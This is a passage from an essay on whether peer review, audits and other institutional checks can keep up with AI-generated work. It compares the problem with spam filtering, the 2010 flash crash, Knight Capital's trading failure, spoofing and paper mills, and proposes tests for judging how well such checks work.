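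Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words may be easier to spot because they often read oddly. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to notice, because the reader has to realise that something is missing. AI checkers also have trouble with omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI systems on them. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

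Those seven also show a weakness in a standard way of estimating how many errors remain. Suppose one checker finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second checker found half of the errors that the first found, so the 15 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes 30 in total. Together the two found 25, which leaves about five. But this works only if the checkers miss errors independently, so the estimate leaves out errors that look right to both of them.

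In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. The average number it found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. People examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, and in a separate test the tool found 60% of planted errors. Most of the mistakes were minor. The rise fits the second view, but hurried writing and overworked reviewers could also explain it. ICLR papers from 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT, already averaged 4.1 mistakes, and the study did not separate papers written with AI from the rest.

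Some errors are discovered only later, when a company fails or a trial's raw data turn out to be invented. But the number of known cases may rise only because more people are looking for them.

A more direct test would give checkers the same errors in two versions, one in rough human prose and one polished by AI. If they caught the errors equally often in both, polish would not be hiding them. Institutions could also check a random sample of accepted work against its code and raw data. You and colleagues propose random audits of accepted papers to deter authors from gaming the proxies, but audits would also supply the missing count of errors that got through. If the audits found few serious errors, and no more than in similar work from before 2022, the second view would be wrong about that check.

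## The view that institutions adapt and that the old checks caught little

People who hold the third view expect institutions that notice a problem to adopt reforms such as random audits of accepted papers. They have two independent arguments. The first is that institutions adapt to new technology, as they have before. The second is that the old checks caught so little that AI can do less damage than people who hold the other two views think.

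### The case for adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but over decades, because people and organisations first have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their factories around it. AI seemed to be following the same path. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

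Slow adoption gives institutions time to build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing emails as an example. A request to an AI model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so restrictions on the model do little good. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they worked against human fraudsters too. A journal could likewise check references and data without trying to find out who or what wrote the text.

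Institutions can also use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to find security flaws. Fuzzers have long tested software on a scale no human could match, and criminals could download them as easily as anyone else. Fuzzers still became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

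That advantage doesn't carry over well to the four checks. A company testing its own software can see more of it than an attacker can, but a peer reviewer sees less than the author, and an auditor sees less than the client. Giving both sides the same AI doesn't close that gap unless the checker also gets the raw data or evidence from a third party.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about science than their word "normal" might suggest. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), they say that AI has so far done science more harm than good, "stretching many of its processes to the breaking point." They compare trying to speed up research by producing more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the hold-up is at a toll booth. Reviewers don't normally examine the code behind a paper, and often they can't. Researchers pledged to share the data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers but never did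 so for 93% of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI tools that spot errors or rerun a paper's analysis could help, but only if journals and funders encourage that kind of work.

Their later statements put more weight on reform. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody foresaw. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call institutions an important source of stability but say they need "serious reforms". For example, they ask whether drug testing could be faster, and what prevents some of it from being done by computer simulation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that the framework holds unless a discontinuity occurs, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

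So the argument is now that institutions can cope if they change in time. That claim is hard to refute or rely on without knowing how much time they have.

### When the extra work is worth having

Some of the extra work that AI creates for institutions deserves their attention. In a lecture in February 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that almost everyone who goes to court without a lawyer now uses AI. He expects many more claims, because the cost and availability of lawyers used to limit the number. If he is right, the old caseload partly reflected who could afford a lawyer. Tomlinson and Meers, who report the lecture, note that a rising caseload can be a sign of better access to justice, but that a rapid rise can also cause delays that make justice worse.

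Researchers who write in a second language are in a similar position. The Atlantic's *Science Is Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) attributes part of the surge in manuscripts to scientists who need help presenting their research in English.

A court or journal that forced filings or submissions back to their old level would therefore shut out some people with good claims or good research. That is a reason to add capacity instead of barriers, but the capacity is still hard to find. It is also unclear how many of the extra filings and submissions are good.

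### Munger's case for rejecting bad papers because they are bad

Journals are already adapting, often through desk rejection, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to reviewers. *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* (Reiter, 2026) describes the practice at TACL, a computational linguistics journal where Reiter is an editor-in-chief. In some months the editors desk-reject two-thirds of submissions, for reasons that include invented citations and weak content. A second editor checks every desk rejection except those based only on format.

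Kevin Munger, a social scientist and journal editor, argues in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (2026) that other journals should be just as aggressive. He wrote in December that three reputable journals had asked him in two months to review papers he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three required authors to disclose AI use, but in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. When he raised this, the editors said they would do nothing, and some said their publishers had ruled out formal enforcement.

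His solution avoids the question of who wrote the paper. Editors have full discretion, so they can reject a paper because its prose falls below academic standards, without mentioning AI. The special issue he is editing allows AI at every stage, as long as the authors verify the output and it is good.

Munger's main reason is editors' time. He guesses that finding reviewers, collecting their reports and reaching a first decision takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection. If a desk rejection takes 15 minutes, desk-rejecting 100 bad papers takes 25 hours and putting them through review takes 500 hours, not counting the reviewers' own time.

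Some evidence suggests that editors can pick out these papers. Newport's *Easy is Overrated* reports figures from a journal whose editors did not know how much AI each paper had used. They desk-rejected nearly 70% of papers that made heavy use of AI, against 44% of papers written without it. They eventually accepted 3.2% of the heavy-AI papers and 12% of those with little AI.

However, Munger's rule works only if bad papers are badly written. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us* predicts that competent political scientists will each use AI to write hundreds of papers a year, most of them methodologically sound but not very interesting. Editors can't desk-reject those papers for their prose, and the rule doesn't catch well-written papers with invented data. It could also penalize researchers who write in a second language and don't use AI.

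Some reviewers are setting their own limits. Signers of the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. The statement acknowledges that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and that looking for it is not a long-term solution. Munger, too, is now much less likely to review for journals that pass such papers on to him.

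### Whether adaptation comes soon enough

Even if institutions adapt eventually, the harm may come first. Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede this for cyberattacks, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They recall that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience.

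Institutional checks have the same mismatch in speed. An author can start using AI in an afternoon, whereas a journal has to agree on a policy and, in Munger's experience, may need its publisher's permission to enforce it. Some organisations also adopt AI quickly. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, most pull requests carried an AI label within a year of the publication of *AI as Normal Technology*, although *AI as Normal Technology* predicted slow adoption most firmly for work where mistakes are dangerous.

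Institutions that adapt late also leave earlier errors in place. A journal that starts checking references today will stop new fabrications, but it still has to find and correct those in papers it has already published.

Other critics doubt the historical comparison itself. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks, because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. Their examples include social media and junk food, which are much broader problems than faulty papers or false accounts. A better guide is how long particular institutions took to recover from particular floods.

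### What reviewers caught before AI

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni published *The rise and fall of peer review* in Experimental History in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. He treats universal peer review as a 60-year experiment that failed. His evidence includes three studies in which researchers planted major errors in papers and reviewers caught 30%, 25% and 29% of them. He suggests that reviewers miss so much partly because they almost never look at the data, where errors and fraud are most likely to be.

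*Keep calm and carry on* (2022) describes an experiment, published in 2008, in which Schroter and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (2015), the papers all reported randomised trials, the kind of study doctors rely on to choose treatments.

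These results don't measure how often a journal would have accepted the papers. A reviewer who finds three major errors has ample reason to recommend rejection, even after missing six others. Editors also tend to use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find 64%, although in practice they would probably tend to miss the same ones and so find fewer. A paper with a single serious flaw is more worrying, because a reviewer with that success rate would miss it about seven times in ten.

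Other research from before chatbots also suggests that peer review caught little. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) cites a finding that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

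On this view, AI has exposed an existing weakness. *Science has a slop problem* blames careers that reward the number of papers over accurate reporting. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, says that publication counts and journal prestige were imperfect proxies for scientific contribution long before language models. Financial audits share this weakness, since tip-offs bring company frauds to light more often than the annual audit does.

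If the old checks caught little, less is lost when they fail. Suppose reviewers stop 29 of every 100 flawed papers. If AI made the reviewers useless, the number getting through would rise from 71 to 100, or 41%. If they had been stopping 70, it would more than triple, from 30 to 100. But this assumes that the number of flawed papers stays the same. AI may raise it, and a weaker check may encourage more people to cheat.

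### What a weak check can still do

A check can prevent fraud that it would probably have missed, because people who might cheat don't know whether they will be the ones it catches. Someone who cares only about money will cheat if

*chance of passing × gain from passing > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.*

Suppose a cheat gains $10,000 if a fake passes and loses $50,000 if it is exposed. If the check exposes a quarter of fakes, the expected gain is $7,500 and the expected loss is $12,500, so cheating doesn't pay. If it exposes only a tenth, the expected gain is $9,000 and the expected loss is $5,000, so cheating pays. A check that misses three-quarters of fakes may therefore deter most people from trying, and a further drop in its catch rate could lead to many more attempts.

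Mastroianni himself mentions a case that supports this. When a journal editor began asking authors for their raw data after submission, half of them refused and withdrew their papers. Some may have had honest reasons, such as patients' privacy, but the editor suspected that some of the data had never existed. The same request would deter fewer people now if they could have AI invent the data.

Deterrence also depends on the penalty for being caught. Authors whose papers fail peer review usually just send them to another journal, as Mastroianni points out, so a rejection does them little harm. A finance director who forges invoices or a doctor who invents patients risks prosecution, so a weak check may deter more fraud in audits and trials than in publishing.

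Mastroianni replies that a weak check can be worse than none, because its approval makes people trust work that nobody has properly examined. He also thinks that bad papers do science little harm in the long run, since progress depends on the best work. But his own example of misplaced trust, the paper that linked vaccines to autism, stayed in a prestigious journal for 12 years and may have put parents off vaccinating their children. The argument that the best work matters most applies even less to the other checks. Investors, for example, need the accounts of the company they own to be right, however good other companies' accounts are.

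### Where the three views part

The views lead to different expectations on six questions that evidence could settle.

1. Did institutions contain earlier floods? Spam and automated trading are the closest precedents. The adaptation argument gains support if the harm fell while the volume kept rising, but it also matters how many years that took and how much legitimate mail or trading the defences blocked.

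2. Can checking capacity grow as fast as the work? Submission counts can't answer this alone. The first view is wrong about a journal that receives three times as many papers and still finds the same share of planted errors in them, without long delays.

3. Does better AI output ease the load? It should if checkers spend most of their time on rubbish. Greenhalgh (2026) quotes The Verge's contrary verdict that the crisis in science gets worse as AI gets better at producing competent papers. The volunteers who maintain curl, a program for transferring data, have received both poor and competent AI reports, so their total workload is a useful test.

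4. Does outside evidence defeat forgery? AI can forge a bank statement, but it can't make the bank confirm the balance. The second view gains support if forgers often manage to fake the confirmation too, or if auditors rarely ask for one.

5. Do physical requirements protect a check? A clinical trial needs patients, and AI can produce only their records. If invented data turn up as often in trials whose sites inspectors visit as in trials that nobody visits, the need for real patients offers little protection.

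6. Can AI do the checking? Researchers can plant errors, including omissions and mistakes typical of AI, then count how many an AI checker misses and how many false alarms people have to sort through. A checker that misses the same errors as human reviewers would help with volume but do little about errors that look right.

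## Spam and automated trading: what happened when machines outran people before

Years before chatbots became common, email providers and stock exchanges had to deal with machines that worked faster than people could check them. Both gave most of the routine checking to software instead of hiring enough people to keep up. The software took years to get right, and it caught obvious problems much better than disguised ones.

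### Why spam paid

In 2008, sending a million advertisements by post cost at least $250,000, whereas a spammer could have a million emails sent for less than $80. A campaign makes money as long as

*chance of a sale × profit per sale > cost of sending one message,*

so when sending costs almost nothing, almost nobody has to buy.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how few people bought from spam. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers (a botnet) that criminals controlled remotely by sending orders through relay machines. They ran eight of the relays and changed the links in the spam that passed through, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One copy imitated an online pharmacy, and the researchers counted a sale when a visitor reached its purchase page.

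Over 26 days, nearly 350 million pharmacy emails produced 28 sales, or about one for every 12.5 million messages. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88. The researchers' relays handled only about 1.5% of the computers in the Storm botnet, so they estimated that the whole campaign earned around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying these rates to other spam, since 28 sales in one campaign is a small sample.

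Even so, the margins look thin. If the pharmacy kept half the revenue, as was common, the spammer earned about $4 per million messages, far less than the market price of sending them. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid little for delivery. If so, defenders could hurt the business without blocking every message. But a spammer could make up for blocked messages by sending more, and by 2008 spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion a day.

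### How filters learned to recognise spam

A Bayesian filter compares how often each feature of a message appears in spam and in genuine mail. In a hypothetical example where half of all mail is spam, the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 1.

| Word in the message | Share of spam containing it | Share of genuine mail containing it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 10% | 0.5% | × 20 |
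| discount | 15% | 3% | × 5 |
| Tuesday | 2% | 8% | × ¼ |

A message with all three words has odds of 25 to 1 (20 × 5 × ¼) of being spam, or a 96% chance. The calculation wrongly treats the words as independent, but it can still sort mail usefully. Williams explains in a blog post that the filter also improves with use, because people correct it whenever they mark or unmark a message as spam.

Spammers responded by changing their wording. If the message leaves out "pills", the odds that it is spam drop to 1.25 to 1, which is too close to even for the filter to classify it reliably. Storm automated this with templates and word lists that made every message different. Varied wording was therefore a problem for filters long before language models, although Storm's templates could not produce a fluent letter about the recipient's own job.

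It's harder for spammers to disguise where a message comes from. Suppose the sending computer is on a blacklist that covers 30% of spam and only 0.1% of genuine mail. That multiplies the odds by 300, so the message without "pills" now has a 99.7% chance of being spam.

Spam blacklists worked quickly. Kanich and colleagues followed 40,864 computers in the Storm botnet and found 81% of them on one widely used list. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. After a computer was listed, most email domains accepted less of its mail, though many small domains seemed to have no effective defences.

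Blacklists are one form of sender reputation, in which a provider judges a message partly by what the same computer or domain has sent before. New senders have no record, but according to an estimate reported by CircleID, more than 95% of computers that start sending mail are sending spam. A provider can therefore treat new senders with suspicion without blocking much legitimate mail.

Reputation is useful only if spammers can't borrow someone else's, and email originally let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now make that harder:

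- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, which the recipient's provider checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC ties those two tests to the address the reader sees, and lets the owner ask providers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

None of these defenses shows that a message is honest. A fraudster can register a new domain and authenticate it correctly, or steal a password and send mail from a real account. That matters for phishing, in which a fraudster tries to get a password or a payment by posing as someone the reader trusts. Phishing can be harder to notice than bulk spam, because a spammer needs millions of deliveries, while a fraudster who needs one accountant to pay a false invoice may send only a few messages. AI makes those messages easier to write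 well, so reputation and authentication protect people better from bulk spam than from a single convincing email.

### Why email never came with a charge

Another proposal, made by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor in 1992, was to require the sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. Someone who wrote a few dozen emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would run out of computing time.

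In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer takes a line of text containing the recipient's address and the time, and keeps changing a number in it. It stops when a standard scrambling function turns the line into a string that starts with enough zeros. If the string must start with 20 binary zeros, this takes about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average, while the recipient can check the answer by running the function once.

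In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first considered a spammer who bought computers that cost up to $1 a day each to run, and who wanted a profit of $1 a day from each. If advertisers paid 0.1 cents a message, as they once had, each computer would have to send 2,000 messages a day. To prevent that, each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

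Criminals could also use other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them, and aimed to limit spam to 1% of genuine mail, or 250 million messages a day. That allows each hijacked computer 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. But an average computer sent about 60 genuine messages a day, not counting mailing lists, so its puzzles would take nearly six hours a day. Records from a large British internet provider suggested that the limit would hinder 13% of legitimate users, because people tend to send mail in bursts.

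According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable. A charge separates honest senders from dishonest ones only if the dishonest ones find it harder to pay, and these senders would have been using other people's electricity. Submission fees have a similar weakness if a paper mill's customers can easily afford them.

### How far defenders contained spam

Laurie and Clayton cite an estimate that 65% of email in 2004 was spam, or nearly two spam messages for every genuine one. In tests the year before, the best commercial filters let through only about six spam messages for every 100 genuine ones. So people with good filters saw a small fraction of the spam, and they could usually recover from the junk folder any genuine message that the filter had misclassified.

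Kanich and colleagues wrote in 2008 that years of competition between spammers and defenders had changed how spammers delivered spam but had not significantly changed the problem itself. Dwork and Naor's proposal was by then 16 years old, and the volume of spam was still growing. The defences made email usable for most people, but this took a multi-billion-dollar industry. These measurements also date from long before AI could write a convincing email.

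### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

In financial markets, a mistake could do far more damage in a few minutes. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share indexes were already down 4% when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. They released preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their main report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

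MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the regulators' summary. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the level of the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale of that size, which used people as well as programs, the company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program took about 20 minutes.

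Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. When they tried to sell and found too few buyers willing to hold the contracts, they began trading the same contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

All that trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. If other people trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, a 9% target means selling about 900 in the next. If the same contracts change hands three times, the target rises to 2,700, even though nobody new wants to own them. Whoever chose the program's settings had relied on high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. It usually was, but this time much of the volume came from the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

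At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' computers had automatically paused trading because prices were moving fast, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to continue. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and their traders could follow only some of the shares. With so few buyers and sellers left, some orders were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares sold for a penny or $100,000 each.

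That evening the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40 p.m. Sales at half the earlier price were not canceled. On June 10, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

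In November 2010 the SEC also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop mistaken or excessive orders before they reach an exchange. The rule was in force on August 1, 2012, when a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened. Knight was adding new code to eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody was assigned to check the work. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched it on. The old code had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. It lost that ability in 2005, when Knight moved the counting function without retesting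 the rest.

So when 212 customer orders arrived at the missed server, it kept sending orders for them. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for each of those minutes.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old code, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Senior staff noticed a huge position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen relied on people to spot trouble, didn't show the limits that applied and lagged when trading was heavy. While engineers looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on the old code there too.

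Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were collecting, but no software enforced it. Knight's mistaken trades left it with positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. An automatic block at $2 million might have prevented most of the damage.

Knight had also reviewed its controls under the new rule and concluded that they complied. The SEC found that Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router itself failed. The rule required controls, but someone still had to check whether they would stop a real mistake. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

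### Limits, price bands and halts

Markets now have automatic checks at several points. A broker's software should refuse to send an order that would push the broker or a customer over a financial limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or appears to duplicate another order.

Exchanges also block trades at extreme prices. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes the "limit up-limit down" plan for doing this, which followed the flash crash. Each share has a reference price, based on its average price over the last five minutes. For most of the day, large companies' shares can trade no more than 5% above or below it. If the reference price is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the best offers stay at one of those limits for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for at least five minutes. The limits were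 twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day.

A separate rule stops the entire stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close.

### August 24, 2015: when the halts added to the trouble

These checks faced a hard test on August 24, 2015, when American markets opened after steep falls in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of investments but trade like a single share, were hit especially hard. Gerig and Murphy report that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused at least once.

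The market-wide halt was not triggered because the index that should have triggered it was partly out of date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, a repost of the SEC staff's summary, explains that many companies on the New York Stock Exchange had not begun trading by 9:35, and that the official S&P 500 index used their Friday closing prices until they did. If half of an index still uses Friday's prices and the other half has fallen 10%, the index shows a fall of only 5%. The official index fell 5.2% at its lowest, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%.

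The halts in individual securities also caused problems. According to *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015), 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows, interrupting a recovery. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines* adds that some securities were halted again within a minute of reopening, and that exchanges had different rules for restarting trading and handling pending orders. ICI represents fund companies, which had reason to blame the exchanges rather than their own ETFs, but it also accepted that the halts themselves had worked.

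The late openings in New York don't explain everything either. Nadig points out that a fund holding only Nasdaq shares, which opened on time, also traded far below the value of its holdings. Gerig and Murphy found that ETFs with the biggest surges in trading were seven times as likely to have their trading paused as those with the smallest.

Exchanges later adjusted the rules again. Markets Media describes an amendment to the price-band plan meant to reduce repeated halts by giving exchanges consistent bands when trading reopens. More than five years after the flash crash, the new checks were still failing in unexpected ways, but each failure was public within minutes and left a detailed record to learn from.

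### The manipulation that took five years to reach court

The regulators' 2010 summary centred on one fund's very large sale. In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) announced charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, alleging that he had contributed to the conditions behind the crash. It accused him of spoofing, or placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them.

According to the complaint, Sarao's software placed four to six very large orders to sell E-Mini contracts, a few price steps away from the best offer. Other traders could see these orders and might conclude that prices were about to fall. As prices moved, the software moved the orders too, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to go through. Sarao could then profit from the price movements the orders caused. On the day of the flash crash, the program ran for more than two hours before the sharpest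 fall, with orders worth close to $200 million. Sarao allegedly used it on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015.

In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). In a proposed settlement of the civil case, he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including May 6, 2010, and faced more than $38 million in penalties. The law firm Hagens Berman says a whistleblower it represented helped the authorities bring the case.

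None of this shows that Sarao caused the crash by himself, since the fund was also selling and buyers were scarce. Officials responded to the collapse in prices within weeks, but the false orders looked like ordinary ones. They passed through the same exchange day after day, and no alarm stopped them, even though this was one of the most closely recorded markets in the world. Price bands and halts would not have caught them either, because each order was at a believable price.

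### What journals and auditors lack

Email and trading had several advantages when they built these defences. The table compares them with journals and financial audits.

| | Email | Share trading | Journals | Financial audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic feedback | Users mark spam | Prices and positions update constantly | Little, and often years later | Little until a company fails or someone talks |
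| Cost of one mistake by the checker | Usually small | Small for a short pause | Small for many papers, grave for some medical ones | Potentially very large |
| Speed and visibility of failure | Fast and obvious for bulk spam | Fast for a crash, slow for spoofing | Usually slow | Usually slow |
| Can people undo the harm? | Mostly | Sometimes | They can retract a paper, but not its effects | They can correct accounts, but seldom recover all the money |
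| Who can impose rules? | A few large providers | Regulators and exchanges | Each journal or publisher | Regulators and standard-setters |

Feedback may be the most important difference between spam filtering and peer review or auditing. A spam filter gets millions of corrections a day, and users complain if it starts letting spam through. A journal can't tune its review process this way without random audits of accepted papers, and an auditor has much the same problem with accounts that nobody has challenged.

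The automatic checks in email and trading also test for fairly simple things. Software can block an order for being too large without knowing what the company is worth, and a mail provider can reject an email with a forged bank address without reading the message. Some of the checks journals and auditors make are similarly simple, such as whether a cited paper exists or an invoice number appears twice. But it is much harder to write a simple rule for whether an experiment supports its conclusion or a sale really took place.

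Mistakes also last longer in publishing than in trading. The exchanges cancelled thousands of trades the same evening, but journals had dealt with hardly any of the papers with invented references by the time of Topaz's audit. Trading isn't fully reversible either, as Knight's loss shows.

Auditors have authorities that can change the rules for the whole profession, as the SEC did for brokers. Journals have no such authority, so if one tightens its checks, an author can send the paper to another, much as spammers could still reach the domains that had no defences.

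Sender reputation would be particularly risky to copy. It works for email partly because more than 95% of new senders are spammers, so a provider that distrusts all of them turns away few honest people. If one new author in ten were dishonest, a journal that distrusted all new authors would turn away nine honest researchers for every dishonest one.

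## Paper mills: what happened when fakes were built to pass review

Trusting authors with good records would not have kept paper mills out of journals, because a mill can hire a respectable researcher or steal one's name. Mills pick a journal, learn what its editors and software look for, and design papers to pass those checks.

### How a mill gets a paper published

The customers are mostly researchers and doctors who need publications for their careers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, letting someone else write one for them, or writing one for someone else.

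Mills keep their costs down by using templates. A mill can write one paper about a gene and a cancer, then swap the gene or the cancer and keep most of the sentences. Some mills also reuse images. Richardson and colleagues found 2,213 papers linked by duplicated images, in clusters that mostly came out around the same time and from the same publishers, as batches from a mill would. The mill then sells places on the author list, sometimes to people who have never met each other.

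The surest way to get a fake paper through review is to supply the reviewers. *Welcome agent cooperate with us* (For Better Science, 2024) describes a mill that offered $5 per review and posted a table of around 150 journals, with many repeats, where it claimed to have cooperative editors. *Paper mills* (George Washington University), which summarises an investigation by the journal *Science*, reports payments to editors of up to $20,000.

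Special issues make this easier. These are collections of papers on one theme, often proposed and run by a guest editor from outside the journal. Hindawi, a publisher that mills hit badly, describes the usual method in its white paper *Tackling publication manipulation at scale* (2023). The mill pays a real researcher to act as guest editor, or uses an invented or stolen identity. It proposes a theme broad enough to fit almost anything and submits its papers. Its own reviewers then write favourable reports, and the guest editor accepts the papers. BishopBlog (2023) describes a PhD student in Hong Kong who was listed as a guest editor at two journals. His university reported that someone had stolen his identity.

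In a special issue like this, the mill examines its own work, but the journal's records show reviews, revisions and a decision as usual.

A paper mill can get its papers published with the help of only a few editors. At *PLOS ONE*, a large general science journal, Richardson and colleagues looked for editors who had accepted papers that were later retracted more often than chance would explain. They flagged 45 of 18,329 editors for this and similar anomalies. Those 45 had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers but 30.2% of the ones it retracted. The true concentration may be lower, because a journal that suspects an editor will check that editor's other papers more closely.

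### Hindawi and Wiley

Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, bought Hindawi in 2021 for $298 million, according to HEPI's *Trouble at paper mill*. Hindawi charged authors to publish in its roughly 200 journals, so it earned as much from a fake paper as from a genuine one. Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022) reports that one of these journals, *Wireless Communications and Mobile Computing*, grew from about 200 papers a year to 2,429.

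Many of the fakes were easy to spot. James Heathers, who investigates research errors, gives examples in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2* on the blog jamesclaims. One breast cancer paper names two kinds of calcification, "microcalcification and microcalcification." In a special issue he describes, 51 of 62 papers gave contact addresses at a university where the authors didn't work. Many of the addresses were nearly sequential, as if someone had bought a block of them. On average, those papers went from first submission to revised version in about 20 days. Heathers considers that impossible, since an editor has to find at least two reviewers and then wait for their reports and the authors' changes.

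Anyone who read these papers with care would have rejected them. The assumption that fakes can be detected therefore held at Hindawi, but no independent person was looking, so the papers passed unnoticed without having to be plausible.

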